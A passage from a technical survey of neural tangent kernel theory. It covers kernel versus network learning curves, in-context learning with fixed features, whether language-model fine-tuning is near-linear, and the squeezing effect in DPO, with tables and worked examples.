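| 8 | 128 | 16,000 |
| 64 | 16 | 256 |

In the last row, the kernel does as well as if someone had told it which 16 dimensions to use.

Ghorbani and colleagues tested the idea on small images of clothing. On the original images, a network with one hidden layer and its kernel counterparts had similar accuracy. Adding noise to the fine detail of both training and test images spread the variance more evenly across directions. The kernels' accuracy then fell quickly, while the network's fell much less. The researchers also replaced the coarse patterns in CIFAR-10 images with noise, so that only fine detail could identify the object. A small convolutional network again lost less accuracy than its tangent kernel.

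The fit between kernel and task helps indicate how hard the task is, even for networks that learn features. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021) found in *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* that the alignment between a target and the initial empirical kernel ranked tasks well by their difficulty for deep networks.

### Kernels on CIFAR-10

For a few years, CIFAR-10 was the main test of how close fixed kernels could come to trained networks. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) gave the first efficient algorithm for computing a convolutional network's infinite-width tangent kernel exactly. The kernel's best accuracy was about 78 per cent, 10 percentage points above earlier kernels of this type and 6 below the corresponding finite network without batch normalisation and similar aids. Chizat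 and colleagues' linearised networks had reached roughly 60 per cent.

Later that year, Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Enhanced Convolutional Neural Tangent Kernels*, reached 89 per cent, matching AlexNet. The improvement came from knowledge about images that they built into a fixed kernel by hand. They made the kernel tolerant of small shifts of the image and added mirror images to the training set. Their best kernel, however, was the one that corresponds to training only the last layer.

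Kernels did particularly well on small datasets. In *Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks* (2019), a 14-layer convolutional tangent kernel reached 36.6 per cent accuracy with 320 CIFAR-10 images, against 33.2 per cent for the residual network ResNet-34. With 640 images the kernel's lead fell to one percentage point, and with 1,280 the network could do better. Because the result can depend on dataset size, the rate at which each method improves with more data is more informative than a comparison at one size.

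### Learning curves

In *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) measured how quickly test error falls as training data increases. They trained a convolutional network to tell dogs from horses in CIFAR-5M, a large set of synthetic images that resemble CIFAR-10. They also trained the network's initial kernel and its infinite-width kernel, and fitted a power law, n^(−b), to the test error of each. Here n is the number of training examples, and a larger b means that error falls faster as n grows.

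| Model | Exponent b | Increase in data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Network's initial kernel | 0.185 | 42 times |
| Infinite-width kernel | 0.213 | 26 times |
| Trained network | 0.307 | 9.6 times |

The network used the NTK parameterisation, so it would have matched the kernel if it had been wide enough. Its exponent was still higher than the kernel's at a quarter of the original width (0.276) and at 16 times the original width (0.279). Cutting the learning rate to a tenth lowered the exponent only to 0.262. With the training set fixed at 4,000 images, widening the network first raised its accuracy and then lowered it towards that of the infinite-width kernel. More width can therefore reduce accuracy if it suppresses feature learning.

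Vyas and colleagues then tested whether a better fixed kernel would close the gap. When they fitted the empirical kernel from the end of training to the training images, it closely matched the network, in line with the silent-alignment experiments. But the match depended on learning the kernel from all the images. They also froze kernels after training on 16,000 and 64,000 images and fitted each to increasingly large datasets, which gave exponents of only 0.103 and 0.097. The 64,000-image kernel was more accurate, but neither kernel improved with data as fast as the network, which keeps using new images to improve its kernel.

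They also disputed the finding by Fort and colleagues that the kernel changes quickly for a few epochs and then slows down. The kernel's test error hardly changed for about the first 140 batches, or half an epoch, then fell along a straight line on logarithmic axes until the network had nearly fitted its training data. The two sets of measurements are compatible, because a steady improvement with each doubling of training time looks like a slowdown when plotted by epoch.

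Vyas and colleagues measured these exponents on a narrow set of two-class problems, mainly this one and a task with photographs of house numbers, and they do not claim the same gap for every dataset.

### In-context learning with fixed features

Some abilities that researchers associate with feature learning don't require it. One is in-context learning, in which a language model infers a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) showed that a fixed kernel can do a simple version of this.

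Each input to their model is a context of L examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) followed by a new x with no label. A hidden task vector β generates the labels as yᵢ = β·xᵢ plus noise, and the model has to predict β·x. The training contexts use a fixed pool of T task vectors, and the test contexts use new vectors.

This has two natural solutions. The generalising solution estimates β by ridge regression on the context and works for any task. The memorising solution takes a weighted average of the T training tasks, giving the most weight to those that fit the context best. Training favours memorising because every training context comes from the pool, so it is puzzling that trained models often generalise to new tasks.

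Turnbull and Simon's explanation is that rotation-invariant kernels learn low-degree polynomials first, and here the inputs to the polynomial are all the numbers in the context. As the number of training contexts grows, the kernel passes through three phases:

1. It learns a function of degree one, which applies the average training task to x and ignores the examples.
2. It learns a function of degree three, roughly (Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ)·x. The inputs point equally in all directions, so Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ points approximately along β, even for a task that was not in the pool.
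3. It learns functions of higher odd degree, which depend on finer statistics of the pool, such as its skewness. These pull the prediction towards the nearest training task, and the error on new tasks rises again.

The generalising solution is therefore roughly an unfinished version of the memorising one. This also explains earlier observations that in-context learning can appear during training and later disappear.

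The accuracy of the approximation in the second phase depends on the context length L. The degree-three function recovers a fraction L/(L + d + 1) of the task vector, where d is the dimension. This is 64 per cent for 16 examples in eight dimensions and 96 per cent for 96 examples in three dimensions.

On this account, the number of training tasks matters less than how closely their statistics resemble those of a normal distribution. Turnbull and Simon tested this with only four tasks in three dimensions, chosen to have zero mean and equal variance in every direction. A network with random, frozen hidden weights began to learn the degree-three function after about a million contexts. Once it had learned that function, it predicted new tasks almost perfectly. It still had not memorised the four tasks after a billion contexts.

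They then tested transformers, which do learn features. They trained 12-layer models on 256 tasks in eight dimensions, using three pools with the same mean and covariance. The pools differed mainly in their fourth-order statistics, which the theory predicts will drive memorisation. All the models first approached the generalising solution. The model trained on an ordinary random pool began to memorise first, and the model whose pool had fourth-order statistics 0.3 times the usual size began later. The model whose pool had these statistics set to zero kept generalising throughout training.

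The experiment supports the predicted order of learning in transformers, but it doesn't show that their features stay fixed or that learning with fixed features is efficient. The theory predicts the second phase at about L²d²/2 contexts, because the kernel must first fit that many irrelevant quadratic functions. This is 200 contexts for L = 5 and d = 4, but a random-feature network trained by stochastic gradient descent needed between 100,000 and a million.

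Ordinary kernels were so slow that Turnbull and Simon designed a special one for many of their experiments. It has a built-in linear dependence on x and omits the even-degree terms, which the solution does not need. They also checked the predicted eigenvalues on ordinary kernels, but say it is an informed guess that these kernels would go through the same phases with enough data. They accept that feature learning makes in-context learning more efficient. Their analysis covers linear regression with normally distributed inputs, and they leave natural language to future work.

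### Reaching the weak eigenmodes

Researchers can also use the order in which a kernel learns to follow larger models during training, even though their kernels change. *Spectral Reach* (Nikolaou, Scheunemann and colleagues, 2026) measured which eigenvectors of the empirical kernel account for the fall in the loss at a given point in training.

Under gradient flow, the loss falls at the rate ‖∇L‖². If e is the vector of error signals at the outputs and K is the empirical kernel matrix, this rate equals eᵀKe. Nikolaou and colleagues split it into three factors:

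‖∇L‖² = ‖e‖² × tr(K) × χ

The first factor is the size of the errors. The trace tr(K), the sum of the kernel's eigenvalues, measures how strongly the outputs respond to changes in the weights. The third factor is the spectral position:

χ = Σₖ (share of the squared error along eigenvector k) × (λₖ/tr(K))

χ is an average of the kernel's eigenvalues, each divided by their sum and weighted by the share of the remaining error that lies along its eigenvector. Kernel alignment has a similar formula but uses the fixed targets instead of the current errors.

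For the two-input ReLU kernel from the second section, with eigenvalues of 1.55 and 0.45, 90 per cent of the squared error initially lies along the first eigenvector, so χ starts at 0.9 × 0.775 + 0.1 × 0.225 = 0.72. It falls to 0.50 at time 1 and 0.28 at time 2, then levels off at 0.225, when almost all the remaining error lies along the weaker eigenvector. χ falls even though the kernel never changes, because of spectral bias, meaning that error along the stronger eigenvector shrinks faster.

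Computing the eigenvalues is impractical for a large model, but χ can also be calculated by dividing ‖∇L‖² by the other two factors. All three quantities come from the gradients of individual examples, and measuring χ this way less than doubles the compute needed for training.

Nikolaou and colleagues trained language models of several sizes with the Llama 2 architecture on SimpleStories, a collection of short stories, and trained the same kind of model to predict pixels in CIFAR-5M. On both datasets, χ fell by orders of magnitude during training. It levelled off in small models, while in larger ones both χ and the loss kept falling and ended lower. They conclude that larger models can keep learning from weak eigenmodes that smaller ones cannot use. In image classifiers, the ordering by size stayed the same under the maximal update parameterisation, so a difference in feature learning between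 narrow and wide models is unlikely to explain it.

To see what features contribute, they trained only the last layer, once on random features and once on features from a fully trained model. At every size and on both datasets, χ ended lower with the trained features. Both kernels were fixed during this test, so the difference must come from the features learned earlier, when the full model was trained on the same data.

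When all the layers were trained, tr(K) grew during training, whereas it stayed constant with frozen random features. This growth offset roughly a factor of ten of the fall in χ, which helped the loss keep falling. It does not prove that feature learning gives a model access to the weak eigenmodes. Nikolaou and colleagues say that establishing the mechanism would require controlled interventions, such as holding χ fixed or reshaping the kernel's eigenvalues during training. They also trained with AdamW, an optimiser that rescales the gradient separately for each weight, so ‖∇L‖² is not the rate at which their models' loss fell.

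## Is fine-tuning a language model close to linear?

In experiments by Vyas and colleagues, fixed kernels fell behind trained networks because they could not keep improving their features as the data grew. Fine-tuning reduces this disadvantage because it starts from a network that has already learned features from a huge amount of text. The Jacobian at that starting point reflects those features, so a kernel frozen there keeps them.

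Fine-tuning may also require smaller changes to the weights. In the criterion of Chizat and colleagues, κ is proportional to the initial error, which is often small for a pretrained model. Suppose pretraining has left the two-weight network at a = b = 1, with an output of 1. If a new task needs an output of 1.1, κ is 0.05 and training raises the kernel from 2 to 2.2, whereas the kernel doubled when the output had to reach 2. Fine-tuning is therefore nearly linear when the task requires only a small change in the output, but pretraining alone doesn't guarantee this.

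Simon and colleagues write that recent evidence indicates language models are fine-tuned in a nearly linearised regime. *LARK* (2026), which selects examples for teaching a model to reason, assumes a stable kernel. The evidence for such claims is uneven, and much of it comes from short classification tasks.

### Turning a task into a missing word

In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) asked why a model with more than 100 million weights does not overfit when fine-tuned on a few dozen examples. They used RoBERTa-base, which was pretrained to fill in missing words.

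Two common ways to make a pretrained language model classify text are to add a new head for the classes or to add a prompt. To classify a review with a prompt, for example, one can append "It was" and a blank, then compare the model's scores for "great" and "terrible" in the blank. Prompting needs no new weights, and it turns classification into the word prediction task used in pretraining.

Malladi and colleagues say that training shows kernel behaviour if it meets two conditions:

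- Each step changes the outputs by about as much as the current Jacobian predicts.
- The Jacobian stays close to its pretrained value.

Any smooth network meets the first condition if its training steps are small enough. The second condition allows a single kernel to describe the whole run.

They proved that prompt-based fine-tuning meets both conditions in the limit of infinite width if the error signal before fine-tuning, on every example of the new task, tends to zero as the pretrained model widens. This assumption means that an infinitely wide pretrained model would already solve the task perfectly. A model with a randomly initialised head can't satisfy it, because its first predictions are arbitrary.

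A rough check compared the average error signal in RoBERTa-base (width 768) and RoBERTa-large (width 1,024). Across nine tasks, the signal was lower in RoBERTa-large on four, the same on two and higher on three. This gives the assumption little support, though the comparison does not isolate width because RoBERTa-large is also deeper.

### A kernel for Adam

Most practitioners train language models with Adam, which rescales gradients in the same way as AdamW. Early in training and with a small learning rate, Adam moves every weight by about the same amount, in the direction that the sign of its gradient indicates. For a single training example z with error e, the output at x then changes by

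−η sign(e) · K(x, z), with K(x, z) = J(x)·sign(J(z))

where sign(J(z)) replaces each entry of the Jacobian with 1, −1 or 0.

Unlike the tangent kernel, the kernel for sign-based updates is not symmetric. For example, if a model has two weights, with J(x) = (3, 1) and J(z) = (1, −1), the tangent kernel is 2 in both directions. With sign-based updates, a step on z changes the output at x in proportion to 3 − 1 = 2, but a step on x changes the output at z in proportion to 1 − 1 = 0. The size of the error also no longer affects the update, so an almost correct example changes the weights as much as a badly wrong one.

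Since standard kernel regression needs a symmetric kernel, Malladi and colleagues also tried taking signs on both sides, which gave similar results on most tasks. Fine-tuning with sign-based updates also performed about as well as fine-tuning with Adam, which supports the approximation for these short runs. For later training with large batches, they cite a proof by Littwin and Yang that no kernel can describe Adam in general.

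### How often kernel regression matched fine-tuning

Malladi and colleagues tested 14 tasks, including sentiment, news topics, paraphrases and entailment (whether one sentence follows from another). They drew five small training sets for each task, with 16 or 64 examples per class, and ran some further tests with 512. Their kernel regression used the kernel at the pretrained weights to learn a correction to the pretrained model's outputs.

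The table gives average test accuracy for six of the tasks, using prompts and stochastic gradient descent. The gaps are fine-tuning accuracy minus kernel regression accuracy, in percentage points.

| Task | Before training | Kernel, 64 per class | Fine-tuning, 64 per class | Gap, 16 per class | Gap, 512 per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 79.0% | 89.2% | 89.7% | 0.7 | 1.0 |
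| CR (sentiment) | 86.2% | 93.7% | 94.3% | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| RTE (entailment) | 53.1% | 66.5% | 68.9% | 0.0 | 2.1 |
| MNLI (entailment) | 48.1% | 60.4% | 68.7% | 6.2 | 11.0 |
| SNLI (entailment) | 49.8% | 65.5% | 77.3% | 7.9 | 9.3 |
| TREC (question type) | 27.4% | 77.8% | 93.2% | 24.3 | 9.0 |

They report that kernel regression consistently solved 12 of the 14 tasks, and that fine-tuning showed kernel behaviour on eight of those. These counts depend on generous thresholds. A task counted as solved if kernel regression reached 90 per cent of the fine-tuned model's performance. On CR that is an accuracy of about 85 per cent, which the pretrained model exceeded before fine-tuning.

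Malladi and colleagues tested the linear approximation by putting the weights that fine-tuning had reached into the model's linearisation around its pretrained weights. To pass, the linearised model had to recover at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning. With Adam and 64 examples per class, it recovered 93 per cent on SST-2, but only 35 per cent on MNLI and 26 per cent on SNLI. With 16 examples per class, it did worse on MNLI than the pretrained model.

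The threshold for a fixed Jacobian was even looser, allowing the kernel's entries to change by up to 200 per cent on average. On SST-2 they changed by 39 per cent with 16 examples per class and 66 per cent with 64. These are large changes for a kernel that is supposed to be fixed, although the measure also includes uniform growth of the kernel, which affects only the speed of training.

The prompt made a large difference. Malladi and colleagues repeated the experiments without it, using a new head that they trained alone before fine-tuning. Tomihari and Sato found that training the head first reduces how far the features move. Even so, with 64 examples per class, the gap grew from 0.5 to 7.9 points on SST-2 and from 2.8 to 16.4 on QQP, a paraphrase task scored by F1 instead of accuracy.

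When the prompt was reduced to a blank with no added words, kernel regression on SST-2 with 16 examples per class fell from 88.3 to 78.3 per cent, while fine-tuning fell only from 89.0 to 88.1. Fine-tuning can apparently make up for a poor prompt by changing the model's features, which kernel regression cannot do.

Malladi and colleagues also blame the failures on poor prompts. The TREC prompt added little more than a colon, and the prompt for MNLI and SNLI produced ungrammatical text when the answer was "Maybe". This explanation is plausible, but they did not include those three tasks when they compared different prompts. The pretrained model's accuracy does not predict where the kernel works either. The kernel did badly on MNLI and SNLI, where the pretrained model was well above chance for three classes, and did well on RTE, where the pretrained model was near chance.

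### Why LoRA can leave the kernel unchanged

Many later studies use LoRA, in which the small addition to each pretrained matrix W is a product BA. B has only a few columns and A only a few rows, so together they have far fewer trainable numbers than W. Training starts with one factor random and the other at zero.

At initialisation, one of LoRA's two factors is zero and the other is random, so the random factor has no gradient. The gradient of the zero factor is a random projection of the gradient that W would have received. Random projections approximately preserve inner products if they have enough dimensions, and the kernel consists of inner products of gradients. Malladi and colleagues used this to prove that LoRA starts with approximately the same kernel as full fine-tuning, up to scale. If full fine-tuning shows kernel behaviour, LoRA follows nearly the same path. The result does not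 imply that LoRA makes fine-tuning linear when full fine-tuning is not.

### A penalty for leaving the pretrained weights

In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) try to enforce linearity by adding (ρ/2)‖w − w₀‖² to the loss, where w₀ is the vector of pretrained weights. Plenk and colleagues did much the same for wide classifiers.

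Their theorems assume gradient flow and a squared loss without the factor ½. Let E be the size of the initial error over the whole training set. Within some distance of w₀, let A be the fastest rate at which the outputs change with the weights, and B the fastest rate at which the Jacobian changes. Then

‖w(t) − w₀‖ ≤ 2AE · (1 − exp(−ρt))/ρ

‖f(t) − g(t)‖ ≤ 2A²E · (1 + 4BE/ρ) · (t − (1 − exp(−ρt))/ρ)

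where f(t) holds the network's outputs and g(t) those of its linearised model, which trains separately.

The weights stay within 2AE/ρ of their starting point however long training lasts, so a stronger penalty keeps them closer.

As the penalty grows, however, the bound on the outputs tends to 2A²Et, which is proportional to training time, rather than to zero, because the linearised model in the proof has no penalty. A very strong penalty holds the real network in place while the linearised model still trains, so the gap between their outputs becomes the full change in the linearised model's outputs.

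The problem appears even if the model is exactly linear. If the output is a single weight that starts at 0 and the target is 1, then with ρ = 2 the penalised model stops at 0.5, while the unpenalised one reaches 1. The penalty can therefore weaken the guarantee for a nearly linear network. Without a penalty, the bound is 4A²BE²t², which is lower than 2A²Et until t = 1/(2BE).

The strong-penalty bound also stops being informative early in training. Neither model's error exceeds E, so their outputs never differ by more than 2E. The bound reaches 2E at t = 1/A², when the unpenalised linearised model still has at least 13 per cent of its error left, even along the component it learns fastest.

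Giving both models the same penalty would make the gap vanish as ρ grows, but only because neither would learn anything. A useful guarantee has to compare the gap with how much fine-tuning changed the outputs.

The bound on the weights does support the narrower claim that, at the weights the real network has reached, the tangent at w₀ approximates the network's outputs to within 2A²BE²/ρ². This justifies using the linear approximation to describe the fine-tuned model, but it does not show that a linearised model trained on its own would reach the same weights.

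Rahimi Afzal and colleagues tested the penalty by training RoBERTa-base with LoRA on SST-2 and on CoLA, where the model judges whether sentences are grammatical. They used cross-entropy and AdamW, and applied the penalty only where the loss gradient was also pushing the weights back towards their starting point.

| Penalty ρ | CoLA: distance | CoLA: output gap | CoLA: accuracy | SST-2: distance | SST-2: output gap | SST-2: accuracy |
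|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 1.47 | 79.7% | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.32 | 80.2% | 0.70 | 3.33 | 93.0% |
| 5 | 0.40 | 1.39 | 80.4% | 0.37 | 2.64 | 91.5% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 1.12 | 79.6% | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.28 | 1.06 | 74.6% | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |

The distance fell steadily as the penalty grew, but the output gap did not. On SST-2, a penalty of 0.5 cut the distance by 72 per cent and increased the gap. The strongest penalty gave the smallest gap on both tasks and also the lowest accuracy. A gap of 1 or 3 is hard to judge as small or large without knowing how far the outputs moved in total.

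### Predicting results from the kernel's eigenvalues

If fine-tuning is close to linear, the pretrained kernel should help predict the result before training starts. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues model fine-tuning as kernel ridge regression with a penalty σ, which leaves a fraction σ/(σ + λₖ) of the error along the eigenvector with eigenvalue λₖ. They propose the condition number, (λ_max + σ)/(λ_min + σ), as a predictor. Computing it from 32 Yelp reviews took about four minutes, while fine-tuning took almost 13 hours.

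Accuracy was higher on tasks with lower condition numbers, though some of the tasks may simply be harder than others. With the same attention weights trained in three layers, the condition number was 2,320 for CoLA, 451 for SST-2, 39 for Yelp and 10 for the film reviews in IMDb, and the accuracies were 73.3, 83.6, 88.2 and 89.5 per cent respectively.

Within a single task, the condition number predicted very little about accuracy. On IMDb, it ranged from 10 to 5,899 depending on which weights Rahimi Afzal and colleagues trained, while accuracy stayed between 89.49 and 89.56 per cent. They argue that σ, which they had kept fixed, should change with the type and number of trained weights.

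The theory does not explain the ranking across tasks either. The smallest eigenvalue was almost always close to zero, so the condition number depended mainly on the largest, λ_max. When the smallest eigenvalue is near zero, the bounds are consistent with anything from an almost perfect fit to no fit at all. A larger λ_max lowers the minimum training error the bounds permit, but in the experiments it was associated with worse results.

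### A kernel that grows without turning

In *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two much larger models, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, with LoRA on a financial sentiment task. The kernel's size changed during training, but its direction changed little, with cosine similarity to the initial kernel staying above 0.99.

To see why direction matters more than size, split the kernel into a multiple of its initial value and a remainder:

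Θₜ = a(t)Θ₀ + R(t)

If the remainder is zero, the speed of training changes but the outputs follow the same path, as in the later stage of silent alignment. Wang and colleagues make this precise by replacing t with a rescaled time u, where du/dt = a(t). In terms of u, training has the fixed kernel Θ₀.

A small remainder adds an error to the velocity of the outputs. If the cosine similarity is at least 1 − ε, the remainder is at most √(2ε)/(1 − ε) times as large as a(t)Θ₀. A similarity of 0.99 therefore still allows a remainder of up to 14 per cent. The theorem bounds the error at each moment but not the error accumulated over training.

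Cosine similarity also depends mostly on the largest eigenvalues. If a kernel has eigenvalues of 1 and 0.01, and the smaller one grows to 0.1 while the eigenvectors stay the same, the similarity between the old and new kernels is still 0.996, although the network now learns the weaker component ten times as fast. A network learns the components with small eigenvalues last, so a high similarity is least informative about the later part of training.

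Wang and colleagues also compared kernel regression with fine-tuning for Llama, using 1,000 examples per dataset. They note that the kernel reached at least 90 per cent of the fine-tuned model's accuracy in all three domains. The table also gives the original model's accuracy, averaged over the same tasks.

| Domain | Before training | Fine-tuning | Kernel regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 72.5% | 77.3% | 71.6% |
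| Law | 58.9% | 52.4% | 54.5% |
| Psychology | 78.8% | 85.1% | 88.4% |

The original model also passed the 90 per cent test in every domain. In finance, where fine-tuning helped, kernel regression did slightly worse than the original model. In law, both fine-tuning and kernel regression made the model worse. The comparison therefore adds little to the direct measurement of the kernel.

The pretrained kernel was more useful for choosing training data. Wang and colleagues used an approximate version of it to select 9,000 general examples to add to 1,000 from each domain. Llama's average accuracy over eight tasks rose to 76.6 per cent, compared with 74.3 per cent for random additions and 74.9 per cent for the best competing method. Gradient similarity in the pretrained model evidently helps identify useful examples, but it could do so even if the kernel changed considerably during fine-tuning.

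### Stability proofs and early stopping

In *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-Tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-Random Initialization*, Sun and Raskutti (2026) prove that the kernel of a sufficiently wide transformer stays nearly constant during fine-tuning. For squared loss, the change in the kernel and the error of the linear approximation both shrink roughly as 1/√d, where d is the width. Unlike Malladi and colleagues, they do not assume that a very wide pretrained model already solves the new task.

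For their proof, they instead assume that the pretrained weights lie within a distance of order 1/√d of the random weights from which pretraining began. The Jacobian barely changes within that distance, so the stability of the random network carries over to fine-tuning. This amounts to assuming that pretraining was lazy as well.

That assumption removes much of the reason for fine-tuning. One of Sun and Raskutti's theorems covers fine-tuning with a new random head. Yang and Hu found that lazy pretraining is useless in this case for very wide, fully connected networks. Real pretraining produces useful features, so a convincing proof would have to start from weights that have moved far from their random initial values.

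Sun and Raskutti's analysis of early stopping depends less on where the kernel came from. Practitioners often fine-tune for only two to five passes through the data. Sun and Raskutti split the error into three parts, which come from what the model has not yet learned, from fitting noise, and from changes in the kernel. The first part shrinks during training while the other two grow, so there is a best time to stop. A good pretrained model has less left to learn and should reach that time sooner.

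Stopping early acts much like ridge regression, because both leave the components with small eigenvalues mostly unfitted. If the kth eigenvalue falls as k^(−2β), the squared prediction error at the best stopping time falls with the number of examples n at least as fast as

n^(−2β/(2β + 1))

The model therefore needs fewer examples when the eigenvalues fall faster. Sun and Raskutti estimated β for GPT-Neo-1.3B from 100 examples per task. They found 0.62 for Amazon reviews, 0.55 for the paraphrase task MRPC and 0.51 for RTE, and the model learned the tasks in that order. Three text-similarity tasks also followed the predicted order.

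The predicted differences are small, however. Halving the error should take 3.5 times as much data with β = 0.62 and 3.9 times as much with β = 0.51. In the experiment, the model came close to its best accuracy on Amazon reviews with fewer than 500 examples, while on RTE it learned slowly and ended with the lowest accuracy. Other differences between the tasks probably mattered more than the difference in β.

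Sun and Raskutti also consider task vectors, the differences between fine-tuned and pretrained weights. In a linearised model, adding two task vectors adds their effects on the outputs exactly. If each vector also leaves the other task's outputs unchanged, the combined model performs both tasks. In GPT-Neo, such combinations worked well even when the vectors were not perpendicular. We would expect this if the model were nearly linear over these distances, but a combined model can be accurate on both tasks without the effects adding exactly.

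### Which kinds of fine-tuning the evidence covers

The four studies differ most in what they measured.

| Study | Main models | Tasks | Length of training | Evidence about linearity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malladi and colleagues | RoBERTa-base, 125 million weights | 14 classification tasks | Up to 256 passes through small training sets | Linearised model's accuracy; kernel before and after |
| Rahimi Afzal and colleagues | RoBERTa-base with LoRA | Grammar and sentiment | 10 passes | Gap between outputs |
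| Wang and colleagues | Two models with 8 billion weights, with LoRA | Finance, law, medicine, psychology | 3 passes in the main tests | Kernel's direction during training |
| Sun and Raskutti | GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion weights | Text similarity and classification | Until validation loss stopped improving | Order in which tasks became easy |

The theory and the experiments often use different losses. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues, like Sun and Raskutti, prove their theorems for squared loss, but most of their tasks are classification. The time-rescaling argument works for any differentiable loss under gradient flow, because it concerns only the kernel. Malladi and colleagues cover Adam, but only early in training.

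The best direct evidence for linearity comes from small sentiment tasks with natural prompts, where the linearised RoBERTa recovered almost all of the improvement from fine-tuning. The same model was far from linear on MNLI and SNLI, so the answer can depend on the classification task. The stable direction that Wang and colleagues found suggests that larger models can also keep much of their initial kernel, but none of these four studies showed that a linearised model of that size reproduces the fine-tuned model's outputs.

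None of them tested long instruction tuning on millions of examples, continued pretraining on a large new body of text, or training on long reasoning traces. Such training has more time to change the kernel and often aims at abilities the model lacks at the start. They also didn't test training on human preferences between pairs of answers.

Reinforcement learning is another gap, because the output equation sums over a fixed set of training examples. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on texts it has written, so each update changes the next examples as well as the errors on them. Even if the kernel were constant, predicting training would require predicting which texts the model will write.

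## What does one training step on a language model do to its other behaviour?

One kernel can describe a whole fine-tuning run only if the run is close to linear. A single step is easier to describe because the kernel barely changes during it. At any point in training, we can use the model's current weights to calculate how a step on one text changes the probability of every answer to another question.

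### Three factors in one update

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, derived a formula for this change. Take a model that answers with one token from a vocabulary of V. For an input x it computes V scores z(x), called logits, and the softmax turns them into probabilities π. After one step of gradient descent on an input x_u with correct answer y_u, the log-probabilities at another input x_o change by

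Δ log π(x_o) = −η A(x_o) K(x_o, x_u) G(x_u, y_u) + O(η²)

This is the output equation from the first section, written for a finite step and carried through the softmax.

- G is the error signal at x_u. With cross-entropy it is π(x_u) − e, where the vector e has a 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others. The step raises the correct token's logit and lowers each of the others in proportion to its probability.
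- K is the empirical tangent kernel of the logits, J(x_o)J(x_u)ᵀ, a V × V matrix. It converts the push on the logits at x_u into a change in the logits at x_o.
- A is I − 1πᵀ, where 1 is a column of ones. It subtracts the average change, weighted by the current probabilities, from every logit's change. Raising all the logits equally leaves the probabilities as they were, so only a token's rise relative to this average counts.

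Ren and Sutherland illustrate the formula with a digit classifier. A training step on an image of a 4 makes the label "4" more likely for other images of 4s and for images of 9s, which the network treats as similar to 4s. The step has almost no effect on the predictions for images of 0s.

Language models produce many tokens, but in fine-tuning the model usually predicts each one from the correct preceding text rather than from its own output. Each position is therefore a separate prediction, and the change at position m of the observed text is a sum over the positions l of the training text:

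[Δ log π]ₘ = −η Σₗ Aₘ Kₘₗ Gₗ + O(η²)

The input at each position includes the answer so far, so the kernel compares answers as well as questions. For example, it can be used to measure how learning one answer to a question affects a different answer to the same question. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the full kernel has 2.5 billion entries for every pair of positions. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which uses the formula to study why models refuse harmless requests, considers only the first token of the answer and approximates the kernel to save memory.

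Like the output equation, the formula uses the kernel at the current weights, so it assumes only a small step, not lazy training. Conclusions about many steps need a further assumption. Ren assumes that the inputs most affected by a given training example stay roughly the same, which is weaker than assuming a fixed kernel. In a digit classifier, the ranking of inputs by how much an example affected them was fairly stable after about 30 epochs, although the kernel's size kept changing substantially.

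The formula assumes plain gradient descent. Adam's rescaling changes the kernel to J(x_o)PJ(x_u)ᵀ, where P is a diagonal matrix, and its momentum adds gradients from earlier steps to the update.

### The squeezing effect

Some training methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), push down the probability of an answer. Each DPO example contains a question, a preferred answer and a rejected answer, and training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Ren and Sutherland found that lowering the probability of an unlikely answer can also make most other answers less likely, while the most likely answer becomes more likely. They call this the squeezing effect.

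For example, suppose a model assigns probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to the tokens red, blue and green, and each logit is a separate weight, so K is the identity matrix. A training step that lowers green's probability reverses the sign of G, so it adds η(π − e) to the logits, where e is now the one-hot vector for green. With η = 1, red's logit rises by 0.7, blue's rises by 0.2, and green's falls by 0.9.

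The weighted average of these changes is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.44. A subtracts this average from each change, so the log-probability changes by +0.26 for red, −0.24 for blue and −1.34 for green. Blue becomes less likely even though its logit went up, because red's went up more.

The table gives the exact probabilities after the same step from three starting points. Blue always starts at 20 per cent.

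| Before: red, blue, green | After: red, blue, green |
|---|---|
| 79%, 20%, 1% | 87.5%, 12.3%, 0.2% |
| 70%, 20%, 10% | 83.2%, 14.4%, 2.4% |
| 50%, 20%, 30% | 67.7%, 20.1%, 12.2% |

In the first row, green has only 1 per cent to lose, but blue loses almost 8 points, and red gains everything that the other two lose. In the last row, green starts with more probability and red with less, and blue is unharmed. To first order, a token other than the rejected one loses probability if

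π(token) < Σπ² − π(rejected)

where the sum runs over all the tokens. The likeliest remaining token always gains. The effect is therefore strongest when the model is already confident and the rejected token is already unlikely.

DPO raises the probability of one answer while lowering that of another. At the first token where the two answers differ, the preceding text is the same for both, so the π terms in their error signals cancel. With separate logits, the other tokens then keep their relative proportions, and there is no squeezing. After that token, the preceding texts differ and the π terms no longer cancel. Ren and Sutherland's simplified error signal for DPO drops these terms at every position, so seeing where the squeezing comes from requires the full expression.

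### Evidence from preference training

Ren and Sutherland tested the analysis on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 410 million to 2.8 billion weights. They trained the models on 5,000 examples from a preference dataset and tracked the log-probabilities of many kinds of answer to 500 of the training questions. Before DPO, they fine-tuned them on the preferred answers alone.

| Answer tracked | Log-probability while training on preferred answers |
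|---|---|
| Preferred answer | Rises throughout |
| Preferred answer to a different training question | Rises more slowly |
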